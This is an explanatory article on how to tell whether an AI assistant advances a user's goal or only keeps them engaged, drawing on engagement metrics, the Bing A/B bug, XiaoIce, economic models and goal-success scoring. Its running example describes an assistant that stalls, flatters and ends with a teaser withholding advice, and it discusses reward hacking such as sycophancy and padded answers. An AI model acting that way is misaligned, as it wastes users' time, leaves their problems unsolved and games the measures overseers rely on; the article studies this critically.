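# How to tell whether an AI assistant is advancing a user's goal or only keeping them engaged

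## Why a long conversation can mean progress or its absence

The companies behind AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude record how many messages a person sends, how long a conversation lasts and whether the person comes back. These records are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a long conversation may mean that a difficult task is moving forward, or that the assistant is repeating itself without making progress, flattering the user or withholding information. Researchers and companies have proposed many ways to tell these cases apart, from counting messages to following up with users weeks later.

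Suppose Ana and Ben each receive a $1,480 hospital bill that lists the same $310 blood test twice. Each wants the extra $310 removed and has a twelve-turn conversation with an assistant, where a turn is one message from the user and the assistant's reply.

Ana describes her bill, and the assistant first tells her that the itemised version will show an error. She pastes it in, and the assistant points out the repeated test. In turn 3 she checks her records and confirms that a nurse drew blood only once. Over the next turns, she and the assistant work out that the hospital's billing office handles disputes, that she has 18 days left to raise one, and that she can pay the undisputed $1,170 in the meantime. In turn 7 the assistant writes a letter. She then corrects the account number, cuts a paragraph of complaint and learns which documents to attach. In turn 11 she finds out where to send the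 letter, and in turn 12 what to do if nobody answers within a month.

Ben pastes his itemised bill into his first message and points to the repeated test. The assistant praises his attention to detail. In its second reply it restates his complaint at greater length, in its third it asks for the bill he has already pasted, and in its fourth it asks which charge worries him, though he has already said. In turn 5 it tells him something he did not know, that he should contact the billing office. The next six replies follow a similar pattern: sympathy, a summary, an offer to write a letter, a question about its tone, more sympathy, and another request for the bill. In the last reply, the assistant mentions a phrase that billing offices find hard to ignore and offers to share it if he is interested.

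Both conversations last 25 minutes, and both users click thumbs-up, Ana because she has a letter and Ben because he feels he has an ally.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 12 | 12 |
| Minutes | 25 | 25 |
| Rating | thumbs-up | thumbs-up |
| Points settled | 12 | 1 |
| Letter sent before the deadline | yes | no |
| $310 removed six weeks later | yes | no |

Ben's conversation contains three faults. *Stalling* means turns that use up the user's time without progress, whatever the cause. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts support. A *teaser ending* is a closing line that hints at withheld content so that the user will ask for more. The teaser may well bring Ben back tomorrow, which would make his record look better than Ana's.

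A long session on a search engine is ambiguous in the same way. *Struggling or Exploring?* (Hassan, White and colleagues, 2014) examined 3,000 long sessions from the logs of Microsoft's Bing, each on a single subject and with at least three different queries. Paid judges labelled each session as exploring (learning about a broad topic) or struggling (failing to find some particular thing). Exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and struggling sessions 4.36, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explorers moved away from the wording of their first query, while strugglers kept rephrasing it. The judges had read the queries before choosing a label, so part of that difference may reflect how they decided. Most struggling sessions were still at least partly successful, and the judges marked somewhat more than 15% as unsuccessful.

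Ben's thumbs-up also has a parallel in real data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the assistant distorts the user's picture of reality or takes over their value judgements or decisions. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential earned a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average where users' actions or value judgements had been distorted, and in those transcripts users often expressed regret. This pattern fits the idea that ratings reflect what users have noticed so far, and Ben has not yet noticed anything. The data cover only people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

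Ratings still tend to rise with progress when averaged over thousands of people. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through practical tasks. Users who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.05 from users who never started one. But the ratings cluster at 1 and 5, and one rating is weak evidence of progress in a single conversation.

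A conversation's length alone does not show whether the user is making progress. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with several exchanges and found that users built on earlier replies to refine their work in 85.7% of them. Those conversations showed 2.67 other skilled behaviours on average, against 1.33 in the rest, and their users were 5.6 times as likely to question the assistant's reasoning. These are correlations, and a longer conversation gives every behaviour more chances to appear. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) links length to romantic interest instead. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed such interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average as after other messages.

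### Goal, progress, engagement and outcome

A *goal* is what the user wants from the conversation, whether stated or inferred, and it may change during it. *Progress* is a change in the user's situation or knowledge that brings the goal nearer. When Ana learns that she has 18 days left, she has made progress, even though nothing has happened to the bill yet. An *engagement metric* is a measure of use, such as turns per session, time spent or return visits, that doesn't include whether the user reached the goal. *Retention*, the share of users who come back after a set period, is an engagement metric. An *outcome* is the state of the user or the task after the conversation, measured outside it.

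OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes success as users leaving once they have done what they came to do, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to what is useful. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats the difference between advancing users' goals and keeping them engaged as a matter of duty. It argues that developers may train freely on signals that track user benefit, that satisfaction scores are an imperfect substitute, and that metrics tied to retention or revenue set the developer's interest against the user's.

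The measures lie roughly along a line, from easy and fast to slow and close to what matters:

| Measure | When it is available | What it reveals about Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Turns, minutes | at once | no difference |
| Thumbs-up | at once, from those who click | both were pleased |
| Return visits | days to months | who came back, without the reason |
| A reading of the transcript | minutes to hours | 12 points settled against 1 |
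| A check on the task itself | hours to weeks | whether the billing office has a dispute on file |
| Later outcomes | weeks to years | whether the $310 is gone, and how each handles the next bill |

Data on return visits takes weeks to collect, but it still only measures use. To check whether a task was completed, OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* advises businesses to define what "done" means and measure it in the system where the work happens, for instance as a customer's problem resolved or a code change that passes its tests. *Beyond Chat* (2025) adds a long-term measure, dependency, such as a reduced willingness to seek help elsewhere.

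### The tools for measuring and training

Developers can also use many of these measures to train the assistant. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces replies, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, as they often do, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points out that raters usually judge one reply in isolation. A clarifying question whose benefit appears three turns later therefore gets little reward.

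The alternative is to score the whole conversation. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to maximise as

J = E[u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T],

where u_t is the value of turn t, T is the number of turns and E is the average over the conversations that the model produces. Everything then depends on the choice of u. If every turn counts as 1, Ana's and Ben's conversations both score 12. If u is the number of points a turn settles, they score 12 and 1. With a charge of 0.2 per turn for the user's time, they score 9.6 and −1.4.

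Each choice of u is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about. *Reward hacking* is raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists sycophancy and padded answers among the common forms of reward hacking. Under the points-settled reward, a model could learn to split one fact into four replies.

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns real users to one of two versions of an assistant and compares the results. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the company still has to choose which result to compare. If a new version gave every user like Ana a conversation like Ben's, the test would show no difference in turns, minutes or thumbs-up.

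Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores conversations against written criteria. Li and colleagues describe the study that popularised the method, in which strong judges agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. However, judges tend to favour text they generated themselves, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

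A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the user in tests or training. With one, researchers can rerun Ben's conversation with a better third reply, which they can't do with old logs alone. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found simulated users wordier, more forthcoming and more easily satisfied than real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated how often an assistant would succeed with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

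An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. Comparing embeddings can show that two of Ben's replies request the same document in different words. But Ana's corrected letter also lies very close to her first draft, even though the new account number gets it to the right file. *Information gain*, the amount by which a turn reduces uncertainty about what the user needs to know, is an attempt to distinguish a small but useful change like Ana's from repetition like Ben's.

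### When the goal is hard to pin down

Unlike Ana and Ben, many users do not know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who requests a personal essay about a hard lesson. The draft feels wrong, but the user can only suggest "a unique tone". The assistant asks what kind of unique tone, and the user has no answer. One draft turns out too intimate and the next too distant, and after several more turns the user realises that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained. The rejected drafts were progress because they helped the user work out what to ask for, though a count of accepted drafts would leave them out.

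Kim and colleagues score each reply by the number of wishes it helps the user discover, |I_{t+1}| − |I_t|, where I_t is the set of wishes discovered by turn t. In their tests with simulated users, instructing one small model to help with discovery lowered its score on a drawing task from 45.6% to 40.0%, because it mostly asked questions that the users could not yet answer. Their formula assumes that wishes only accumulate, but people also drop or change them. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports that leading models did substantially worse when users added details, revised a request or switched tasks partway through a conversation.

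The assistant may also influence a goal that forms during the conversation. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* warns that long use can shift people's preferences towards whatever the system can satisfy more easily. A measure of whether users reached their final goal would then give the assistant full credit even for a goal it had led the user to adopt.

Some people use an AI assistant for the conversation itself. OpenAI's data on ChatGPT messages from September 2026 includes a category called "expressing" for messages that share views or feelings without seeking information or action. For someone who wants company, or an evening of improvised adventure, time spent may be the goal. These people are hard to identify. In the survey behind *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 11.8% of chatbot users chose companionship as their main reason for use, but 46.8% of the others also used companionship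 terms to describe the relationship. Uses also change over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 331 people who kept using chatbots between two surveys, and the number who described companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who get the company they wanted are not necessarily better off, and the same study links sustained companionship with lower well-being through less contact with other people.

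Even people who use the same chatbot for the same purpose disagree about how long a conversation should be. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), some users of a stress-management chatbot wanted more questions so that they could explain a complicated situation, while one with a simple problem said it "didn't need to have that many turns".

Learners pose the opposite problem, since the quick answer may be the worse one. An assistant can solve a student's equation in one turn, or spend twelve turns on hints that leave the student able to solve the next one alone. The twelve-turn version looks worse on speed and no better on task completion. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue from a review of earlier studies that an assistant which covers for a missing skill can give learners a false sense of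 competence, while carefully designed support can help them develop. They conclude that task completion and satisfaction are not enough to judge such a system. Slower help is not always better, though, and Ana does not want to become an expert in medical billing. A student the night before a deadline may want only the answer, even though the course is meant to teach the method. Whoever builds a measure has to decide which of these goals to count, and should state that choice.

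### Stalling without intent

Misunderstanding alone can produce a conversation like Ben's, even if the assistant is not trying to keep him talking. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that models perform about 30% worse when users reveal a task piece by piece than when they state it all at once. It attributes the failures mainly to a gap between what users express and how models interpret it. Training can add to the problem, because a reward that omits some quality gives the model no reason to supply it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that such neglect does not require a malicious agent.

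Long sessions can do users little good even when the company means well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a media platform that wants to maximise its users' benefit but can observe only their engagement. Because people's choices in the moment can conflict with what they want, some users in the model have long sessions and gain very little from them. Changing the content to increase engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on the change. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the model too agreeable, and said afterwards that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

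Measures based on this can therefore ignore motives and score what each turn does for the user. They need more than one reply, because a stalling reply can look helpful on its own. For example, the third reply Ben received asked for his itemised bill, which would have been a sensible request if he had not already pasted it.

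## What engagement metrics record and when they mislead

Companies log the time and user identifier of every message sent to an assistant, and they can calculate the common engagement metrics from little more than that. *Turns per session* is the average number of exchanges in one sitting, and *session length* is how many minutes the sitting lasts. *Sessions per user* is the number of sessions a person has in a given period, such as a month. *Retention* is the share of users who return in a later period. If 1,000 people first use an assistant in March and 400 of them use it again in April, its one-month retention is 40%.

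Companies also have to choose how to define a "session". They can't tell from the logs when a person considers a matter closed, so they usually end a session after a period of silence, such as 30 minutes at Microsoft's Bing. If Ana had taken 40 minutes to check her records before her third message, her twelve turns would have counted as two sessions averaging six turns each, even though she received the same help.

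Each count can rise for good reasons or bad ones:

| Count | A rise can mean | It can also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | harder tasks, useful follow-up questions | repetition, corrections, teaser endings |
| Session length | careful reading, work between messages | confusion, slow replies, a window left open |
| Sessions per user | new tasks for an assistant that did well before | old tasks still unfinished, habit |
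| Retention | lasting usefulness | habit, no good alternative |

### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft made turns per session an explicit goal for XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) treats a higher count as better engagement and describes optimising the system for it. The first version averaged 5 turns, more than the 1 to 3 typical of digital assistants at the time. The fourth version, in August 2016, averaged 23, compared with 9 for conversations between people in Microsoft's own user study. The average stayed at 23 for the next two versions, while active users grew from 150 million to 660 million.

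The designers knew that a bot can easily inflate the number of turns with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which often draw another message, as the third reply to Ben did. Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged the count over millions of users and, typically, one to six months, reasoning that few people keep talking to a bot that gives bland replies. They also accepted features that lower the count. Dimming the lights, for example, shortens a session because it finishes the job quickly, but they expected useful skills like this to bring people back.

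Averaging over months does not fully solve the problem, because people who leave drop out of the average. Suppose half the users have 30-turn sessions, and the other half, who find the bot tiresome, have just as many sessions of 6 turns each. The average is 18 turns, and it rises to 30 when the bored half quit. The loss would show only in the number of active users, which Zhou and colleagues also tracked.

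An earlier account of the project, *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018), treated high turn counts and very long sessions as proof of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. The longest session in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. By the end of that year, Zhou and colleagues described a 30-minute limit on sessions, which Microsoft had set to protect users' health. So even the makers of a companion chatbot did not think more turns were always better.

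Whether designers want more turns or fewer depends on the kind of dialogue. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) lists what a system should be rewarded for in each: few turns when it answers questions or completes tasks, and many when it makes social conversation. Assistants such as ChatGPT do all of these, sometimes within one conversation, so a change in their average turn count could be good or bad.

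One response is to give more weight to whether people come back. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022) describes turns per session as the short-term signal of engagement in information systems and sessions per user as the long-term one. An accident at Bing shows why the two should be kept separate.

### The Bing bug

During an A/B test, a bug made Bing show one group of users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again because the results were bad, and clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. Bing's top executives had set long-term goals of a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. If the company had judged the experiment by queries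 and revenue, it would have kept the bug.

Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere. To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

total queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

The company sets the number of users when it decides how many people to assign to each version in the experiment. Kohavi and colleagues wanted sessions per user to rise, because satisfied people come back with other things to look up, and queries per session to fall, because a good search engine finds the answer in fewer attempts. The total number of queries can rise even when both measures get worse. If the bug had cut sessions per user by 2%, for instance, a 12% rise in queries per session would still have raised the total by about 10%.

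The same arithmetic works for an assistant, with turns in place of queries. Suppose a company tests two versions for a month:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 10 | 7 |
| Turns per session | 4 | 8 |
| Total turns per user | 40 | 56 |

Version B has 40% more total turns than version A, so a company that judged by total use would choose it. But its users start 30% fewer sessions and need twice as many turns in each. If turns per session stayed at 8, version B's total would not drop to version A's until sessions fell to 5, half of version A's figure, and by then the company might have lost many of its customers.

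These numbers are a reason to suspect that B is worse, but not proof. Its users may have started bringing it larger tasks, or may finish in one visit what used to take two. For this reason, Kohavi and colleagues say that queries per session should fall only as long as people complete their tasks. They would have preferred to count queries per task and tasks per user, but there was no good way to tell from Bing's logs where one task ended and the next began.

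Sessions per user can also mislead. Ben's teaser ending may bring him back for another session, while Ana has finished her letter and may have no reason to open the assistant for weeks.

A very short session is just as hard to interpret. Someone who searches for tomorrow's weather may read the forecast on the results page and leave without clicking anything. Search researchers call this *good abandonment* because the search worked. Someone who sees nothing useful and gives up leaves the same record. Kohavi and colleagues warn that a fall in queries per session can mean that people are succeeding faster or that more of them are giving up.

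An assistant puts almost every answer directly on the screen, so when it succeeds at a small request, the user normally leaves without doing anything more, which is called good abandonment. Suppose 100 people each ask one question and leave, 70 with a correct answer and 30 in frustration. The company then adds "Would you like to know more?" to every reply, and 50 people say yes out of curiosity or politeness. The average rises from 1 turn to 1.5, but the number of correct answers stays at 70. A company that treated short sessions as failures would count the change as an improvement.

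### Staying longer than one wants to

People may take extra turns because they still need something, but they also continue when they would rather have stopped. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

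The model treats a person as two decision-makers, an impulsive side that reacts only to the item in front of it and a reflective side that looks ahead. It defines what the person really wants as the reflective side's preferences. Each post or video has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, in which case the person goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side gains an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and after each item its interest continues with probability q. With every item, the person also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

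A visit then has two phases. While the interest lasts, the person consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Afterwards, impulse can hold them for another p/(1 − p) items, which bring nothing and still cost W each. Adding the phases gives the expected length of the session, T, and the expected benefit, S:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective side does not open the app at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

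| Content | q | p | Items per session (T) | Benefit to the user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average session from 5 items to 8. One raises the user's benefit from 5 to 8 and the other lowers it to 2, but a company that sees only session length cannot tell which one it made. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, sessions grow to 10 items and the user's benefit falls to zero. If it goes any further, the user quits altogether, right after the company has recorded its longest sessions. The paper proves that whenever only p changes, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a benefit of zero.

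In the model, compelling content can benefit the user, because the same quality can make an item more valuable. Suppose the value of each item rises with its pull, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Engagement is a good guide to the user's benefit up to p = 0.5, where the benefit peaks at 6 with an average of 6 items. Beyond that point engagement is misleading, because sessions continue to lengthen, up to about 13.6 items, while the benefit falls to zero.

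The model was designed for social media and fits an assistant only loosely. A teaser ending plausibly works like a rise in p, since it prompts the next message before the user has considered whether to send it. But the model treats items as independent, whereas Ana's letter in turn 7 was valuable because of what she had settled in turns 1 to 6. The model also assumes that people correctly estimate the average value of a visit to them. Ben thinks he has an ally, so he could keep returning to conversations he would avoid if he were better informed.

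Even so, the model supports treating return visits as better evidence than turns, because people decide whether to open the app on reflection but may continue on impulse. A return therefore shows that the person expects some benefit, but not how much. In the table, the users who gain 8 and the users who gain 2 would both come back.

### The case for engagement data

Much of the case for these metrics rests on the link between people returning to an assistant and expecting some benefit from it. People can switch to another assistant in a minute, so if many who used one for regular work have stopped returning, something is probably wrong. A fall in retention is therefore a useful warning, even where a rise proves little. It works poorly for rare needs, since someone like Ana may not have another disputed bill for years.

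Long-term data can also correct a decision based on misleading short-term results. Greg Linden (2012), commenting on the Bing case, recalled that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon because they immediately raised revenue. Amazon kept the ads for months, until Linden and colleagues could show that they were reducing customer happiness and revenue over the longer term.

Carrigan, in *Regular Claude users are slightly less likely to have personal conversations*, quotes an Anthropic finding that people who had used Claude for longer had a 10% higher success rate, which neither their choice of tasks nor their country explained. Anthropic suggested that early adopters may be more skilled, or that people learn by using the product. People who get poor results may also quit, leaving the more successful users. In that case retention would partly reflect usefulness, but we can't tell from this figure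 alone which explanations are correct.

Engagement data are also cheap, because a company can compute them every day for every user without paying anyone to read transcripts. With millions of users, it can detect small differences. The data include the many people who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They are also hard for a company to distort in its own favor. A team that wants to release a new model can reword an LLM judge's criteria until the scores improve, but it can't change whether someone opened the app. It can still choose a flattering definition of an "active" user, so it needs to settle the definitions before the results come in.

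*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a later book on A/B testing by Kohavi and others, describes how Bing avoids relying on any single metric by weighing revenue against several measures of user experience, including sessions per user. In its example, a change to the site raised revenue dramatically without significantly worsening the other measures. The Bing bug would have been less likely to pass such a test, provided that the experiment ran long enough for frustrated users to start staying away.

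### What the companies say about time spent

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI described success as users leaving with their task done. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI pointed out that its agent can help people while they are away from the app, for example by booking a doctor's appointment. Measuring time spent in the app would not capture that help.

The question became more pressing on 16 January 2026, when OpenAI announced plans to test ads in the United States for adults using the free version of ChatGPT or the cheapest subscription. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the principles for the test, including "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also promised to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue and to keep advertisers from influencing answers. The ads were to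 appear at the bottom of answers, so each additional answer would create another place for one.

The ad test began on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) restated the principles at more length. Its passage on long-term value discussed how ads could help people find products but left out the earlier sentence about time spent. The announcement presents the test as putting the earlier principles into practice, so the omission does not amount to a withdrawal. In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. By October, when OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a more visual format, ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week.

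Anthropic made the opposite decision on ads, though it left open the possibility of changing it. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return. It adds that the most useful conversation might be a short one that prompts no further messages. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. A subscription business also has a reason to care about retention, because people who stop using a product tend to cancel. But on a flat fee, an extra turn brings in no revenue and uses computing power.

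Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned in the week the ads test began. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, Hitzig does not object to advertising itself and expects the first ads to follow the principles. Hitzig worries that later ads may not, because advertising revenue gives the company a strong incentive to override its own rules. The essay compares this with Facebook, whose early promises about users' control of their data eroded under a business model that rewarded engagement. Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous* added that OpenAI's statement about engagement is not binding and it is unclear whether the company has lived up to it.

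Hitzig also cited reports that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, the number of people who use ChatGPT on a given day, and thought it likely that it did so by making the model more flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, supports the first claim. It reported that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the company faced unprecedented competition, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had done well on daily returns in an A/B test, but that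 does not show that anyone made it flattering on purpose.

OpenAI is open about its interest in return visits, and its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of growth. Under Bing's three factors, the promise about time spent is compatible with the target for daily users because time spent depends heavily on how long each session lasts. Daily active users depend on how many people use the product and on how many days they use it.

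A company can therefore reach a target of 5% more daily users by winning new users or by bringing existing ones back more often. Suppose 700 people use an assistant every week, on 4 days each, so that 400 are active on an average day. To reach 420 without new users, the company needs each person to come on 4.2 days a week, or one extra day every five weeks. It could do this by improving the assistant so that it handles more of people's work, which benefits them, or by ending replies with teasers. The daily figure rises by 5% either way, and even if teasers caused the rise, OpenAI could still say truthfully that it had not optimised for time spent.

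## Measuring whether the user's goal was met

Counts of visits can't show whether people got what they came for, so some developers score the conversations. *Mind the Goal* (Piskala, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Amazon did this for AIDA, a workplace assistant that answers employees' questions about things like expenses and can request leave or book a meeting room.

The team scores each goal rather than each session, because one session can contain several. A language model reads the session and marks each turn as either starting a new goal or continuing the most recent one. In one of the paper's examples, an employee asks about a policy, then about a project, then for a translation, which counts as three goals.

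The model then judges each turn a success or a failure. A goal counts as met only if all of its turns succeeded, so an employee who had to rephrase a question before getting the right answer has an unmet goal. The *goal success rate* is the share of goals met:

goal success rate = goals in which every turn succeeded ÷ all goals

Each failed turn also gets a label for one of seven causes: misunderstanding the request, refusing without good reason, finding no relevant documents, finding the wrong ones, a technical fault, sending the question to the wrong department's system, or a request beyond the assistant's abilities. The goal gets the same label as its earliest failed turn, on the assumption that the first mistake contributed most to the failure.

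Three language models do this labelling independently, and any label that two of them choose stands. If all three labels differ, a human expert decides. But success or failure has only two possible labels, so at least two models always choose the same one, and two lenient models can pass a bad reply without human review.

In a sample of 1,915 goals, AIDA met 1,488, or 77.7%. Of the 427 failures, 164 came from finding no relevant documents and 116 from misunderstanding the request, so the engineers knew where to start. The success rate rose from 64% in February 2025 to 78% in April. The team credits new features such as better search and clarifying questions, but employees may also have learned what to ask.

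For goals that took two or more turns, the rate was only 66%. Piskala and colleagues conclude that longer exchanges are riskier, but the strict rule would produce a gap by itself. If 85% of turns succeed regardless of conversation length, 85% of one-turn goals succeed, but only 72% of two-turn goals (0.85²) and 61% of three-turn goals (0.85³).

The strict rule can miss the difference between Ana's conversation and Ben's. Ben's goal fails, but so does Ana's if the judge blames the assistant for the wrong account number in her first draft. Piskala and colleagues mention a more lenient rule that gives partial credit based on the share of successful turns. Under that rule, Ana would score 11/12 and Ben 1/12. The failures in Ben's conversation are also hard to classify. Asking for a bill he has already pasted might count as a misunderstanding, but none of the seven causes covers sympathy that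 doesn't advance his goal.

The score also depends on where one goal ends and the next begins. A four-turn session with one failed turn scores 0% if it contains one goal and 50% if it contains two. The method assumes that a goal's turns are consecutive, so if Ana had switched to another topic and then returned to her bill, it would have counted her dispute as two goals. Human experts disagreed with the models about goal boundaries or the quality of turns in 13% of conversations, and about causes in 17%.

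### When the judge has to guess the goal

Employees usually bring AIDA a clear request, but people who use general chatbots often don't. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a small OpenAI model to judge whether conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, were completed, partially completed or not completed. Two of the paper's authors then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. One agreed with the model on only 52% and the other on only 39%. By design, the sample included many of the rarer unfinished conversations, and estimated agreement across all of WildChat is higher, at 72% and 81%. Many of the disagreements were over conversations with nothing to complete, such as one in which the user typed "Hi" and the assistant asked how it could help.

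Judges do much better when researchers write down in advance what success requires. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate mobile phones, a language model and human annotators gave the same verdict on 95.7% of the individual criteria. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what the user wanted.

A judge may also be too lenient. Suppose an assistant meets 60% of its users' goals, and the judge passes all of these successes and a quarter of the failures. The judge will then report a success rate of 70%. This would matter little for comparing two versions of the assistant if the judge were equally lenient with both, but a new version that is better at sounding finished could score higher without meeting more goals. Piskala and colleagues warn that their own method may miss fluent but false answers. For example, a judge that reads only Ana's transcript can't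 know whether 18 days is the right deadline.

Developers also can't use dialogue quality as a substitute for completion. *ToolTurns* (2026) scored AI agents on whether they completed users' requests and on five aspects of dialogue quality. The agents ranked quite differently on the two scores, with a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Alternatives to a judge

For some tasks, a program can check the result without reading the conversation. It can run tests on code or check a database for a booking. If a real database would be too expensive to build, a language model can keep track of what it would contain. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) tried this and found that the model's version was correct after 46 of 50 sampled changes.

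These checks are reliable only if they define success correctly. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) used a checker for software commands that rejected some correct answers because two of the models often wrote them in the wrong format. Many goals, such as understanding a diagnosis, leave nothing to check. Even where a record exists, such as the billing office's list of disputes, an assistant in a chat window usually can't see it. If Ben later phoned the office himself, the record would show a success that the assistant did little to bring about.

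*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs neither a checker nor labelled answers. It assumes that each conversation has one goal and that most users reach it. The researchers add a marker after the last reply in each of an assistant's past conversations, then train a small language model to predict that reply and the marker. The model then reads a new conversation without the marker and predicts what comes next. The conversation counts as complete if the model predicts the marker. If it predicts another message, the conversation counts as incomplete, and the predicted message hints at what is missing.

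On online shopping tasks, this method classified 92% of conversations correctly, the same as a judge model almost nine times larger. On a mixture of database and computer-terminal tasks, it classified 98% correctly, compared with the judge's 97%. But it was right on only 47% of programming conversations, where the assistant often solved the problem in its first reply and the user could always ask something more.

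Soroka and colleagues made the incomplete examples in these tests by cutting finished conversations short at random points. Real failures often end in an ordinary way, with a polite but wrong answer or a user who says thanks and gives up. The method might catch Ben's conversation, because the natural reply to a teaser is "yes, please". But if an assistant ended most of its conversations with teasers, the model would learn that finished conversations end that way.

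The same paper describes two more measures. The first groups conversations by the user's goal. A language model summarises what each user wanted, an algorithm groups similar summaries by their embeddings, and the language model selects which groups to merge. Repeated runs gave very similar groups on most of the datasets. The second measure counts the different replies a model might plausibly have given at a certain point, on the theory that many divergent replies signal a higher risk of error. Soroka and colleagues had no record of errors to test this theory against.

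The most direct way to learn a person's goal is to ask. For *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) collected about 2,100 conversations in which participants described their own goal and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. Researchers can use such ratings to test automatic judges. A language model that read the full transcripts identified the higher-rated of two conversations in 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Ratings were about 0.08 points lower for each extra turn, and about 0.11 points lower in troubleshooting, but they did not decline steadily in creative tasks.

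However, Ben was pleased with his conversation too, so he might have written "get the $310 removed" as his goal and still given full marks. The sample goal in the paper begins "I wanted the model to", which suggests that participants described their goals after the conversation, which could have changed what they remembered wanting. Outside a study, people who give up also have little reason to fill in a form.

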